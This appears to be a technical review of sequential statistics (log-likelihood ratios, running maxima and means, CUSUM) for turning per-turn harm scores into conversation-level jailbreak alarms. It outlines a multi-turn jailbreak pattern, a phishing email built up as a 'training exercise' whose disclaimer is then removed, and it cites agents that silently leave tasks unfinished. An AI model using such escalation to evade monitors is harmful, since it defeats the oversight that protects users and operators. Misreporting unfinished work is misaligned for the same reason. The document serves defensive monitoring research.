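# Sequential detection statistics for combining per-turn harm scores in conversations

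## Conversations as sequences of harm scores

Sequential detection is the branch of statistics concerned with deciding, after each new observation, whether to act or wait for more. Its standard methods grew out of industrial inspection in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers now apply them to conversations with large language models, where each observation is a harm score between 0 and 1. A safety classifier assigns a score to each piece of the conversation, with higher scores meaning more harmful content. The problem is how to turn a growing list of scores into a decision about the whole conversation.

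The main reason to combine per-turn scores is to detect multi-turn jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse, and a multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages. For example, someone who wants a fraudulent email in a bank's name might first ask what makes a bank's letters look trustworthy. They then ask for a sample warning email for a staff training course, with a closing line that identifies it as an exercise. Next they ask for a shorter version in a more urgent tone, and finally they ask the model to remove the closing line.

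A classifier that scores each message separately has little evidence for each score. It might give the sample email 0.3, the urgent version 0.4, and the request to delete one line perhaps 0.05. If a single message needs 0.7 to trigger an alarm, none of these does. The 0.3 and 0.4 are a little higher than ordinary conversation would produce, so a rule that adds up evidence across messages could use them. But the 0.05 carries no information, and combining scores can't recover any. The scorer would need the earlier messages as part of its input.

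Similar attacks are common in the data researchers use. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, sorted 48,339 jailbreak conversations by strategy. In the largest group, about half of the total, users wrap their requests in a persona, a scholarly purpose or a piece of fiction. Each turn may look benign in isolation, and only the direction of the whole conversation reveals the user's intent.

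### The monitoring loop

Throughout, a turn means one user message together with the model's reply. The scorer is the classifier or model that gives turn *t* its score *s_t*. A monitor built on a scorer runs the same loop at every turn:

1. Score the turn.
2. Update the statistic *S_t*, a running number computed from all scores up to now. For most rules the previous value and the new score are enough.
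3. Compare *S_t* with a threshold *h*.
4. If *S_t* is below *h*, let the conversation continue. Otherwise raise an alarm.

The alarm turn is therefore *T* = min{*t* : *S_t* ≥ *h*}, with *T* = ∞ if *S_t* never reaches *h*. Ordinary turn-by-turn filtering is the special case *S_t* = *s_t*, which ignores earlier turns. Detection rules differ only in step 2.

In step 1, some studies score only the user's message, some only the model's reply, and some the whole conversation so far. A monitor that scores the user's message before the model replies can block the reply, but a monitor that needs the reply can block it only if the operator holds it back until the score arrives. Studies also define turns differently. Hu and colleagues count every message as a turn, so eight of their turns are four turns as defined here.

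### Three detection problems

The harm in a conversation can be arranged over time in more than one way, and the arrangement determines which branch of statistics applies.

Some conversations contain a single harmful turn among benign ones. Hu and colleagues built 903 training conversations like this, each with one adversarial turn at a random late position. Finding such a turn is a problem of outlier detection, which checks whether any one score lies too far outside the range that benign conversation produces. The other turns add no evidence of harm, so a rule that averages over them dilutes the harmful turn's score.

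A conversation can also be harmful from its first turn. In that case, every score comes from the same source, either benign use or an attack, and the task is to decide which in as few turns as possible. Statisticians call this sequential testing of two hypotheses. The nearest category in the same training set has 9,839 short conversations that open with a harmful request and become more specific. These conversations match the textbook version only loosely, because it assumes that scores stay at one level.

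In the remaining case, which calls for change detection, the conversation starts benign and turns harmful at an unknown turn. The dataset from Hu and colleagues contains 4,986 conversations that begin on a harmless topic and drift over 6 to 34 messages, so the point of transition is hard to place even in hindsight. A hypothesis test can stop once there is enough evidence that a conversation is benign, but a change detector has to keep checking until the conversation ends, because ten benign turns are no evidence that the eleventh will be benign. A rule that lets early benign turns offset later harmful ones will therefore respond late.

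An operator does not know which of these problems the next user will pose, so a deployed rule will meet all of them.

### Measuring errors and timing

The conversation false-alarm rate is the share of benign conversations that set off an alarm at any turn. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) combines the per-turn scores of user messages into one number per conversation and reports 121 false alarms in 10,066 benign conversations, or 1.20%. The average run length is the expected number of benign turns before a false alarm. This measure comes from the inspection of production lines, which have no natural end, and has the advantage of not depending on how long conversations last. Power, also called recall, is the share of harmful conversations in which the monitor raises an alarm.

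Measuring the timing of an alarm at turn *T* requires two more turns: the onset *ν*, when the attack begins, and *c*, when the model gives its first harmful reply. The detection delay is *T* − *ν*, so an alarm on the turn of onset has delay 0. The lead is *c* − *T*, which is positive when the alarm comes before the harmful reply and negative when it comes after. If an attack starts at turn 4, the alarm sounds at turn 6 and the first harmful reply comes at turn 8, the delay is 2 and the lead is 2. The delay and lead always add up to *c* − *ν*. That total depends on the attack and the model's resistance, and the detection rule only determines how it is split between delay and lead.

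Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proposed the lead as a measure in *SafeDream*, along with a detector also called SafeDream, which belongs with the CUSUM rule. They found that five guardrail classifiers scoring each turn independently all had negative average leads, from −0.07 to −0.59 turns on their main benchmark. A negative lead was almost unavoidable for at least one of the five, WildGuard, because they ran it on the model's replies, so it had no harmful reply to flag before the first one appeared.

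The average lead depends on how missed attacks are counted and how a harmful reply is defined. A missed attack has no alarm turn, and the formula that Yan and colleagues give has no rule for counting it, although WildGuard missed 27% of the attacks on that benchmark. To decide which replies were harmful, Yan and colleagues had three classifiers vote on each one. The average lead of another guardrail, GuardReasoner, was −2.83 turns when a reply needed one vote to count as harmful, −0.18 when it needed two, and +0.25 when it needed all three, where a negative lead means a late alarm.

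A larger lead is also not always better, since a monitor that raises an alarm on the first turn of every conversation has the largest lead possible. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by marking two turns in each of 1,139 records of AI agents using software tools (not chats): the turn with the earliest sign of danger and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor model follows the record step by step and either continues or interrupts. GPT-4o, the best of sixteen models, interrupted between the two marks and named the right kind of risk in 40.74% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro interrupted before there was any sign of danger in 64.27% of cases. Every record did lead to a hazard, so measuring power alone would have counted those premature stops as detections.

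### Why per-turn accuracy settles none of this

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on a conversation whenever its scorer flags any turn. Across 100 benign conversations of ten turns each, the scorer wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 turns, so it is right on 99% of them. If the ten mistakes fall in ten different conversations, the conversation false-alarm rate is 10%. If they all fall in one, for example because its user is writing a crime novel, the rate is 1%.

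Conversation length also affects the false alarm rate. If false positives occur independently with probability *p* per turn, a benign conversation of *n* turns produces a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average run length is 1/*p*, or 100 turns for *p* = 0.01. The median conversation in the test set of Hu and colleagues has 8 messages, or four turns, and at this *p* a benign conversation of that length would produce a false alarm 3.9% of the time. Their longest conversation has 102 messages, or 51 turns, and the probability at that length is 40%.

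The share of harmful turns caught likewise doesn't determine power, delay or lead. Suppose every attack has four harmful turns and the model complies on the second. If the scorer flags two turns in each attack, it catches 50% of harmful turns and power is 100%. Flagging the first two gives a delay of 0 and a lead of +1, while flagging the last two gives a delay of 2 and a lead of −1. If the scorer instead flags all four turns in half of the attacks and none in the rest, it still catches 50% of harmful turns, but power drops to 50%.

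Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested two detectors on attacks that use word-substitution ciphers, once with the complete request in a single prompt and once with the request split over several user messages. On complete prompts, the detectors' false-positive rates were 10.98% and 10.67%. On the split versions, when each user message was scored alone and a conversation counted as flagged if any message was, the first detector flagged 51.22% of benign conversations and the second flagged all of them.

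Repetition alone could explain the first detector's false-alarm rate, because independent errors of 11% per message would produce at least one false alarm in about 50% of six-message conversations. It cannot plausibly explain the second detector's rate of 100%. Qiu and Li had chosen both thresholds on complete prompts, and fragments of a prompt probably get different scores. The test is also hard, because about half of the benign conversations contain harmful vocabulary by design. When Qiu and Li gave the first detector all user messages so far instead of only the latest one, its false-alarm rate fell to 21.95% and its share of missed attacks fell from 6.34% to 4.23%. The second detector still flagged every conversation. An operator therefore has to set the threshold on whole conversations, using the scorer in the form in which it will run.

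### Attempts and successes

All of these rates depend on which conversations are labeled harmful. Some researchers apply the label whenever the user attempts a jailbreak, others only when the model complies. Hu and colleagues note this difference and keep each dataset's definition. In their training set, a conversation is harmful only if the model complies.

The choice between labelling conversations by attack success and by attack attempt can change what an error rate means. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports 6,000 four-turn attacks on six models, run with a sequential monitor. The attacks succeeded 2,526 times, and the monitor raised 829 alarms, 306 on successful attacks and 523 on failed ones. The paper uses success labels, which give a power of 306/2,526 = 12.1% and a false-positive rate of 523/3,474 = 15.1%. With attempt labels, all 829 alarms are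 correct, so power is 829/6,000 = 13.8%, and the false-positive rate is undefined because the set contains no benign conversations. The monitor performs badly with either set of labels, but the 15.1% does not estimate how often it would interrupt an ordinary user.

Success labels also make a monitor's error rates depend on the model it monitors. In the same experiment, the attacks succeeded in 5.0% of runs against one model and 75.7% against another, so a sequence of messages that counts as harmful with the second model will often count as clean with the first. In live use, a monitor that halts a conversation in time also prevents the reply that would have made its alarm count as correct. Replaying recorded conversations to the end avoids this problem.

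Attempt labels suit a monitor that is meant to interrupt, since it has to act before anyone knows whether the attack will work. The lead, however, exists only for attacks that succeed. Attempt labels also leave open how much harmful content makes an attempt. Corll's benign set includes 60 conversations with one suspicious message among three or four innocent ones, on the view that an isolated phrase should not trigger a block, but Hu and colleagues count a conversation with a single inserted turn as a jailbreak. Corll's rule flagged none of the 60. If those conversations had been labeled attacks, its power would have been 82.4% (534 of 648) instead of the reported 90.8% (534 of 588).

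### Four example streams

The detection rules are easier to compare on the same few numbers. The four streams below are inventions, simple enough to check by hand.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, one spike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
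| C, a step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, a ramp | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Stream B illustrates the outlier problem, with its onset at turn 5. Stream C illustrates a change at turn 4; without its first three turns, the conversation would be harmful from the start. Stream D represents slow escalation, an attack whose scores rise gradually or stay only slightly above the benign level. Its onset is turn 2, the first turn above its starting value, but none of its scores up to turn 5 is higher than the highest score in benign stream A.

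The streams include no model replies, so they can be used to measure detection delays but not leads. Later sections apply illustrative thresholds to the streams, and these thresholds are not set to equalize false alarms across rules. If one rule raises an alarm on stream D at turn 6 and another at turn 9, the second may simply have a stricter threshold.

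## Turning a classifier's score into evidence

A score of 0.3 appears at turn 4 of the benign stream A and at turn 5 of the ramp in stream D. Whether it is evidence of an attack depends on how often attack turns and benign turns get that score. If 6% of attack turns and 2% of benign turns score about 0.3, the score is three times as likely on an attack turn as on a benign one. If the share is 2% for both, the score is not evidence either way, even though it is the highest in stream A.

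This factor is the likelihood ratio, and the log-likelihood ratio is its logarithm (natural logarithms throughout):

ℓ_t = log [ p(s_t | attack) / p(s_t | benign) ]

The log-likelihood ratio ℓ_t is positive when the score is more likely under an attack than under benign use, negative when it is less likely, and 0 when it is equally likely under both. The likelihood ratios of independent turns multiply, so their logarithms add, and each turn's ℓ_t can be added to a running sum.

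The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests, gives a reason to prefer this increment. When observations are independent and both distributions are known, no other statistic computed from the same observations has higher power at the same false-alarm rate. But the test uses only the scores, and the lemma doesn't rule out that information was lost when the scorer reduced each message to one number. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe, 2015) proves that nothing is lost if the score always rises with the likelihood ratio of the full message. All messages with the same score then have the same likelihood ratio, which is also the likelihood ratio of the score. A scorer that ranks messages correctly is therefore good enough, even if its scores are inaccurate as probabilities.

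### The log-odds identity

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 20% of the turns with a score of 0.20 are harmful. Let π be the share of harmful turns in the data used for calibration. Bayes' rule then gives

s / (1 − s) = [ p(s | harmful) / p(s | benign) ] × π / (1 − π)

The left side is the odds of harm after seeing the score, and the last factor is the odds before seeing it. Writing logit(s) for the log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), and taking logarithms gives

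logit(s) = ℓ + logit(π), or ℓ = logit(s) − logit(π)

Suppose 5% of the training turns are harmful and a turn gets a calibrated score of 0.20. The prior odds of harm are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, and the odds after the score are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.0526 = 4.75, and its natural logarithm is 1.56. The turn is still probably benign, but a score of 0.20 is almost five times as likely for a harmful turn as for a benign one. A score of 0.05 would leave the odds unchanged, and a score of 0.01 would have a log-likelihood ratio of −1.65.

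The prior in this formula comes from the calibration data, not from the rate of attacks in live use. If half of the training turns had been harmful, a score of 0.20 would have a ratio of 0.25 and a logarithm of −1.39, which is evidence for benign use. Training sets are often close to balanced (49% of Hu and colleagues' training conversations are jailbreaks), so an operator has to know the proportion of harmful examples before interpreting a low score.

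Harmful turns also differ from attack turns, because attacks contain innocuous messages. Suppose 40% of the turns in an attack are harmful and the other 60% get the same scores as benign conversation. The ratio for a score of 0.20 is then 0.4 × 4.75 + 0.6 = 2.5, with a logarithm of 0.92. The ratio can't fall below 0.6 (a logarithm of −0.51) however low the score is, so an innocuous message is only weak evidence that the user is innocent.

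### Three ways to obtain increments

The simplest method is to convert the score to log-odds and subtract a constant. If the score is calibrated, the right constant is logit(π). If it isn't, the operator can first correct it with labeled turns, for example by isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies. An operator with no labeled attacks can estimate a baseline from benign turns, and SafeDream also subtracts a baseline. The baseline should be higher than the average log-odds of benign turns, because subtracting that average gives benign turns a drift of exactly 0, and their running sum will eventually cross any threshold. True log-likelihood ratios have a negative drift on benign turns and a positive drift on attack turns.

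An error in the constant would hardly matter for a single turn, because adjusting the threshold could offset it, but in a sum the error grows with every turn. If 5% of the calibration turns are harmful and the operator assumes 2%, each increment is too high by 0.95. After ten turns the sum is too high by 9.5, so the likelihood ratio is overstated by a factor of about 13,000.

The second method doesn't need calibrated scores. The operator collects scores from benign turns and from attack turns, estimates both distributions, and divides one by the other. The shares in this example are invented:

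| Score | Share of benign turns | Share of attack turns | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| above 0.1, to 0.3 | 15% | 30% | 2 | 0.69 |
| above 0.3, to 0.6 | 4% | 20% | 5 | 1.61 |
| above 0.6 | 1% | 10% | 10 | 2.30 |

Weighting the log ratios by the shares gives a drift of −0.36 per benign turn and +0.48 per attack turn. As Cranmer and colleagues point out, a poor scorer loses power under this method, but the ratios remain valid as long as the two distributions are right. The estimated ratios are least reliable in the tail. With 1,000 benign turns, the row for scores above 0.6 is estimated from only ten of them, and changing that count by one standard error moves the ratio from 10 to 7.6 or 14.6. If no benign turn had scored above 0.6, the estimated ratio would be infinite.

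The distributions also have to be fitted to realistic conversations. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, chose a threshold using 183 synthetic benign conversations and then applied it to 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of logged chats. The threshold flagged more than 90% of the real conversations. The synthetic ones were polished, uncontroversial and mostly two turns long, so both content and length probably contributed to the high rate. Score distributions fitted to the same synthetic conversations would have been just as misleading.

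The third method is to train a new classifier to tell attack turns from benign turns. Trained on equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier outputs *c* = p(x | attack) / [p(x | attack) + p(x | benign)], so the likelihood ratio is *c*/(1 − *c*). The input *x* can include more than the harm score, such as the turn number or the output of a second scorer. This makes the method the most flexible, but also means it needs the most labeled attacks. A real classifier's *c* may be miscalibrated, and Cranmer and colleagues expect better results from fitting the distributions of *c* than from using *c*/(1 − *c*) directly.

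### Extreme scores and clipping

Many classifiers are overconfident, meaning their scores lie too close to 0 and 1. Suppose a scorer doubles the correct log-odds. A turn whose correct score is 0.20 gets 0.06, and with π = 0.05 its increment falls from 1.56 to 0.17. A turn whose correct score is 0.01 gets 0.0001, and its increment falls from −1.65 to −6.25. This almost erases the modest evidence needed to detect slow escalation, and it lets a single innocuous message cancel several suspicious ones.

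Log-odds magnify differences between scores near 0 or 1. Scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 are close together, but their log-odds are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. A score of exactly 1 has log-odds of plus infinity, and a score of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity. Once a running sum reaches minus infinity, no later finite value can raise it. Rounding can produce exact zeros, and so can isotonic regression when the lowest-scoring calibration turns are all benign.

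The usual fix is clipping, which replaces any score below a small ε with ε and any score above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01 and π = 0.05, increments range from −1.65 to 7.54, so a single turn can still cross a threshold of 5. With ε = 0.10, they range from 0.75 to 5.14. Every increment is then positive, so any benign conversation triggers an alarm if it lasts long enough. The lower clipping limit therefore has to be well below π.

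Clipping the increments instead of the scores allows a separate limit at each end. A ceiling of 3 with a threshold of 5 prevents any single turn from raising an alarm on its own. This protects against stray high scores but delays detection when a user makes one blatant request. A floor limits how much an attacker can lower the sum with innocuous messages, but it also weakens the negative drift on benign turns. In the table above, raising the lowest log ratio from −0.69 to −0.22 moves the benign drift from −0.36 to +0.01, so the sum no longer falls during ordinary conversation.

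### Scoring one turn or the whole conversation

So far, each score has depended on one turn. A scorer that reads the whole conversation so far can also catch requests like the one to remove the closing line of the sample email, but its scores mean something else. If such a score is calibrated for telling attack conversations from benign ones, subtracting the prior log-odds gives

H_t = log [ p(x_1, …, x_t | attack) / p(x_1, …, x_t | benign) ]

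where x_1, …, x_t are the turns so far. H_t is already a running total. Let e_i be the evidence that turn *i* adds to the turns before it, so that H_t = e_1 + … + e_t. Adding up the history-based scores over *n* turns gives

H_1 + H_2 + … + H_n = n·e_1 + (n − 1)·e_2 + … + e_n

When each score H_t covers the whole conversation up to turn t, adding the scores over *n* turns counts the first turn's evidence *n* times and the last turn's once. For example, if a user opens with an odd question whose log-likelihood ratio is 1.5 and then sends four messages that add no evidence either way, the correct total is 1.5, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to 1. The sum of the five scores is 7.5, a ratio of about 1,800 to 1. The difference H_t − H_{t−1} recovers e_t, the evidence from turn t alone, but adding up these differences just gives H_n.

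This problem influenced the design of an audit of chatbots in mental-health conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with psychological vulnerabilities such as depression or mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each of the 6,329 turns in isolation, so that a change in score would reflect the chatbot's latest behavior and not a repeated judgment of the same growing text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole. The average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the whole-conversation score.

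That strong correlation suggests that isolated scores can be enough when the harm is visible in individual exchanges, for example when a chatbot endorses a delusion. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks designed to make every turn look innocent. It also doesn't measure timing, and it can't isolate the effect of context because the two sets of scores came from different models. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their turn scores miss how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones.

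More history doesn't always make a scorer better. Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe, which was designed for single prompts, on windows of one or more user messages and took the highest score in each conversation. GradSafe computes how a model's weights would have to change to make the model begin its reply with "Sure", and measures how closely that change resembles the one for known unsafe prompts. Scoring single messages best separated 537 human-written jailbreaks from the WildChat conversations, and separation declined as the window grew. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to benign text diluting the signal. With a different underlying model, separation was close to chance and the full history did best. In Qiu and Li's experiment, however, adding earlier messages more than halved one detector's false alarms. Whether history helps seems to depend on the scorer, so an operator has to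 test the scorer with and without it.

### Dependence between turns

Isolated scoring prevents double counting inside the scorer, but the turns themselves still depend on one another. The exact probability of a conversation is a product in which each turn is conditional on the turns before it:

p(x_1, …, x_n | attack) = p(x_1 | attack) × p(x_2 | x_1, attack) × … × p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}, attack)

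The simple product of per-turn likelihood ratios does not condition each turn's score on the earlier ones. If a novelist's crime plot earns a ratio of 4.75 on each of five turns, the simple product is 4.75^5, or about 2,400. But if the plot fully explains all five scores, the last four add no evidence beyond the first, and the correct combined ratio is 4.75.

Most cases lie in between. If log-odds are normally distributed and every pair of turns within a conversation has correlation ρ, then *n* turns carry as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten turns count as 2.7 independent turns, and no conversation, however long, counts as more than 3.3. Correlation doesn't change the drift of a simple sum, because means add whether or not turns are independent. But it makes the variance of the sum over ten turns 3.7 times as large, so more benign conversations cross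 the threshold.

The remedy is to estimate the ratio of the joint densities, meaning the probability of the whole sequence under each hypothesis. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, do this with a neural network called SPRT-TANDEM. It assumes that each observation depends on at most the previous *N*. For *N* = 1, the network estimates the log-odds of an attack from each pair of neighboring turns and from each single turn. For three turns, the joint log-likelihood ratio is

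logit P(attack | x_1, x_2) + logit P(attack | x_2, x_3) − logit P(attack | x_2) − logit(π)

Turn 2 belongs to both pairs, so the formula subtracts its log-odds once. Suppose the prior is 50%, each of the novelist's three turns has log-odds of 1.5 alone, and each pair has log-odds of 1.6. The total is then 1.6 + 1.6 − 1.5 = 1.7, while adding the three single-turn values gives 4.5.

A small *N* misses long-range dependence, while a large *N* includes uninformative turns and makes the network harder to train. Ebihara and colleagues found that very large ratios could destabilize training, so their loss function passes the log-likelihood ratio through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. They tested SPRT-TANDEM on three databases of image sequences and videos, but not on conversations, and found that it was more accurate than the alternatives and needed fewer frames.

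Errors in the estimated terms can still accumulate. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) makes this point about a related technique that splits one difficult ratio into a product of easier ones, each with its own estimation error. Alternatively, a single model can estimate the ratio for the whole conversation so far.

### Detectors with built-in memory

The detector from Hu and colleagues has two levels. A language encoder with 278 million parameters converts each message separately, up to 256 tokens (word fragments), into a summary vector. A four-layer network then compares the summaries and can also use individual words from any message. For 24 full-length messages, processing each one separately takes about 1.6 million token comparisons per layer, while comparing all tokens across the messages would take about 38 million.

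After training on 98,626 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks in a test set of 14,038 conversations, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative Hu and colleagues tested, caught 78.3% with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. To measure the value of comparing messages, they replaced the detector's second level with a plain average of the summary vectors. The detector then caught 75.6% of the jailbreaks, and its false-positive rate rose to 4.6%.

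These results are for finished conversations with only the last reply removed. Hu and colleagues describe how to score a conversation after every message and raise an alarm at the first score above a threshold, but they report no detection delays. They leave better calibration to future work, so it isn't safe to treat the scores as H_t without correction.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, which learns when to interrupt a conversation. At each turn, it reads the earlier conversation, the new user message and the model's proposed reply, then passes or blocks the reply. Its target is the first turn at which the reply would complete the information a capable person needs to cause harm. Blocking the reply at that turn has a lead of 0 but still prevents the harm, because the user never sees the reply.

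For training and testing, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 attacks and 8,000 benign conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An attacking model searched for sequences of innocent-looking questions that together achieved a harmful goal, and the benign conversations used similar technical vocabulary. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on labels for individual turns, then used reinforcement learning that penalized it for blocking too early, missing the target turn or blocking a benign conversation.

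| Method | Blocked on the target turn | Blocked early | Missed | Benign conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 84.0% |
| Same model, trained on conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with the same input, untrained | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |

The third row is relevant to any detector trained on whole-conversation labels, which don't mark where the harm begins. The model trained on these labels blocked 63% of attacks early but also blocked 39% of benign conversations. GPT-5.2 missed most attacks even with the full history and the proposed reply, so access to history is not enough either.

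How well TurnGate detects attacks depends heavily on its training domain. It missed 20.8% of cybersecurity attacks after training on cybersecurity and 50.3% after training on chemistry. When the attacker could adapt to its blocks, 26% of attacks succeeded with one round of five attempts, and up to 68% with five rounds.

### What remains for an external statistic

If a history-based score is perfectly calibrated, it already contains all the evidence, so summing it across turns outside the classifier can only make detection worse. The monitor still has to decide when to act on the score. Checking it after every turn gives it more chances to cross the threshold. Hu and colleagues' 2.8% false-positive rate is based on one decision per conversation, and a monitor that also checked earlier turns with the same threshold would have an equal or higher rate. TurnGate decides at every turn, so its benign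 pass rate already includes this effect.

An external rule can also correct for a late onset. Suppose a scorer has learned to distinguish conversations that are harmful from the start from entirely benign ones, and its evidence follows the drifts in the table of invented shares. After ten benign turns, H_t has fallen to about −3.6, and an attack that begins at turn 11 needs seven or eight turns to bring it back to 0. CUSUM avoids this delay by measuring how far H_t has risen above its lowest value so far. A scorer trained on many late-onset attacks may learn the same correction, in which case subtracting the minimum again would make the detector too sensitive.

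A running statistic outside the detector is more useful when the detector has limited memory. The detector from Hu and colleagues keeps only the latest 24 messages, or twelve turns, while the longest conversation in their test set has 102 messages. The statistic can retain evidence from the discarded messages, as long as each update adds only the evidence from the new turn, not the whole score. TurnGate is harder to extend this way because it outputs a decision. Its training weights errors by their severity, so the probability behind that decision isn't a calibrated estimate of harm.

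Some systems combine both kinds of memory. *THRD* (2026) describes a defense in which one component judges the whole conversation safe or unsafe, another rates the risk of each turn, and a third assesses the model's replies. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), THRD merges these into a single score that gives older evidence less weight. A suspicious early message can count twice in that score, once through its own rating and again through the judgment of the whole conversation. The score is therefore not a log-likelihood ratio, and its threshold has to come from tests on complete conversations.

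## The maximum, the mean and rules that combine them

The simplest running statistics take the maximum or mean of the raw scores instead of using log-likelihood ratios, so they require no labeled attacks. An operator can set the threshold using only benign conversations.

### The maximum

The maximum rule keeps the highest score so far, M_t = max(M_{t−1}, s_t), and raises an alarm when M_t reaches the threshold *h*. This happens at the first turn with s_t ≥ *h*, the same turn at which ordinary turn-by-turn filtering raises an alarm. The two rules differ only afterwards, because M_t stays at or above *h* for the rest of the conversation, while later scores may fall below it.

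The maximum therefore adds little to a system that already filters each message on arrival. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different language models and includes a detector for "boiling frog" attacks, in which each message looks benign. The detector scores each user message by comparing its similarity to known jailbreaks with its similarity to benign examples, then takes the highest score in the message history. Taking the maximum doesn't make the detector more sensitive to escalation, since if every message scores low, the maximum is low too. The detector may still help because it uses a different scorer from the ordinary filter and checks earlier messages that may not have been filtered when they arrived.

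Sheta and colleagues took the highest score over windows of user messages. They describe this maximum as a logical OR, since one high-risk window is enough to flag a conversation, and consider it appropriate because one successful jailbreak already counts as a failure. This is a good argument if high scores are reliable, but one wrongly high score is also enough to cause a false alarm.

With a threshold of 0.7, the maximum raises an alarm on stream B at turn 5, the turn of the spike, and on none of the other streams. No rule can have a shorter delay on B. The seven turns at 0.5 in stream C count no more than one such turn would.

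### How false alarms grow with length

Under the maximum rule, a benign conversation triggers a false alarm if any turn reaches the threshold, so the earlier formula for independent errors, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives the false-alarm rate per conversation. If the per-turn rate is 1%, the conversation rate is 18% over 20 turns and 39% over 50.

To keep the conversation rate at α over *n* turns, the per-turn rate *p* must be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*n*), or roughly α/*n*. For a conversation rate of 1%, *p* must be about 0.05% over 20 turns and about 0.02% over 50.

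Rates that low are hard to measure. At 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 benign turns contains about five above the threshold, and a chance difference of two would change the estimate by 40%. Assuming independence usually overestimates the share of conversations falsely flagged, because false positives tend to cluster in a few conversations.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In Qiu and Li's test, the detector that flagged every conversation was still 63.4% accurate, because 63.4% of the conversations were attacks.

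Conversation length can also make a scorer look better than it is. Even if no turn is unusual, a longer conversation tends to have a higher maximum. With normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 turns and 2.2 for 50. If attacks are longer than benign conversations, the maximum will separate them partly by length.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked for this kind of effect in 660 runs of AI agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They wanted to detect runs in which the agent left the task unfinished without reporting an error. They scored each step by how far the model's internal activations were from their average in successful runs, and used the highest step score as the score for the run.

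The result was an AUC of 0.787. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The number of steps alone gave 0.716. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the run score that transcript length could predict, the AUC was 0.679. Length can't be the whole explanation, because on the retail tasks failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones and the detector still reached 0.794.

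### The running mean

The running mean is A_t = (s_1 + … + s_t)/t. A monitor can update it each turn with A_t = A_{t−1} + (s_t − A_{t−1})/t, storing only the previous mean and the turn number. With a threshold of 0.28, the monitor raises an alarm on stream C at turn 6 and on stream D at turn 9, delays of 2 and 7 turns. The mean is 0.30 at both alarms. The mean of benign stream A never exceeds 0.175. The spike in stream B raises the mean to only 0.26, and the benign turns that follow lower it again.

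Recency weighting gives later turns more influence. In the version that Corll examines, the weights rise in equal steps from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the latest. At turn 4 they are 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, so the weighted mean of stream C is (0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2)/6 = 0.23, compared with 0.20 without weights. At turn 5 the weighted mean is 0.30, so the alarm comes one turn earlier.

Neither mean can exceed the largest score. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights, and call the results v_1, …, v_t. They are positive and add up to 1. Replacing every score by the maximum M_t can only raise the total, so

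v_1·s_1 + … + v_t·s_t ≤ (v_1 + … + v_t)·M_t = M_t

At the same threshold, a mean can never raise an alarm before the maximum does, so it is only worth using at a lower threshold. Averaging makes a lower threshold workable because an isolated high score in a benign conversation barely changes the mean.

If every turn scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation runs, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll calls this limit the weighted-average ceiling and concludes that averaging is unsuitable for multi-turn detection. In a set of nine handwritten attacks, five had suspicious phrases in every user message, but their average scores were only 0.3 to 0.5.

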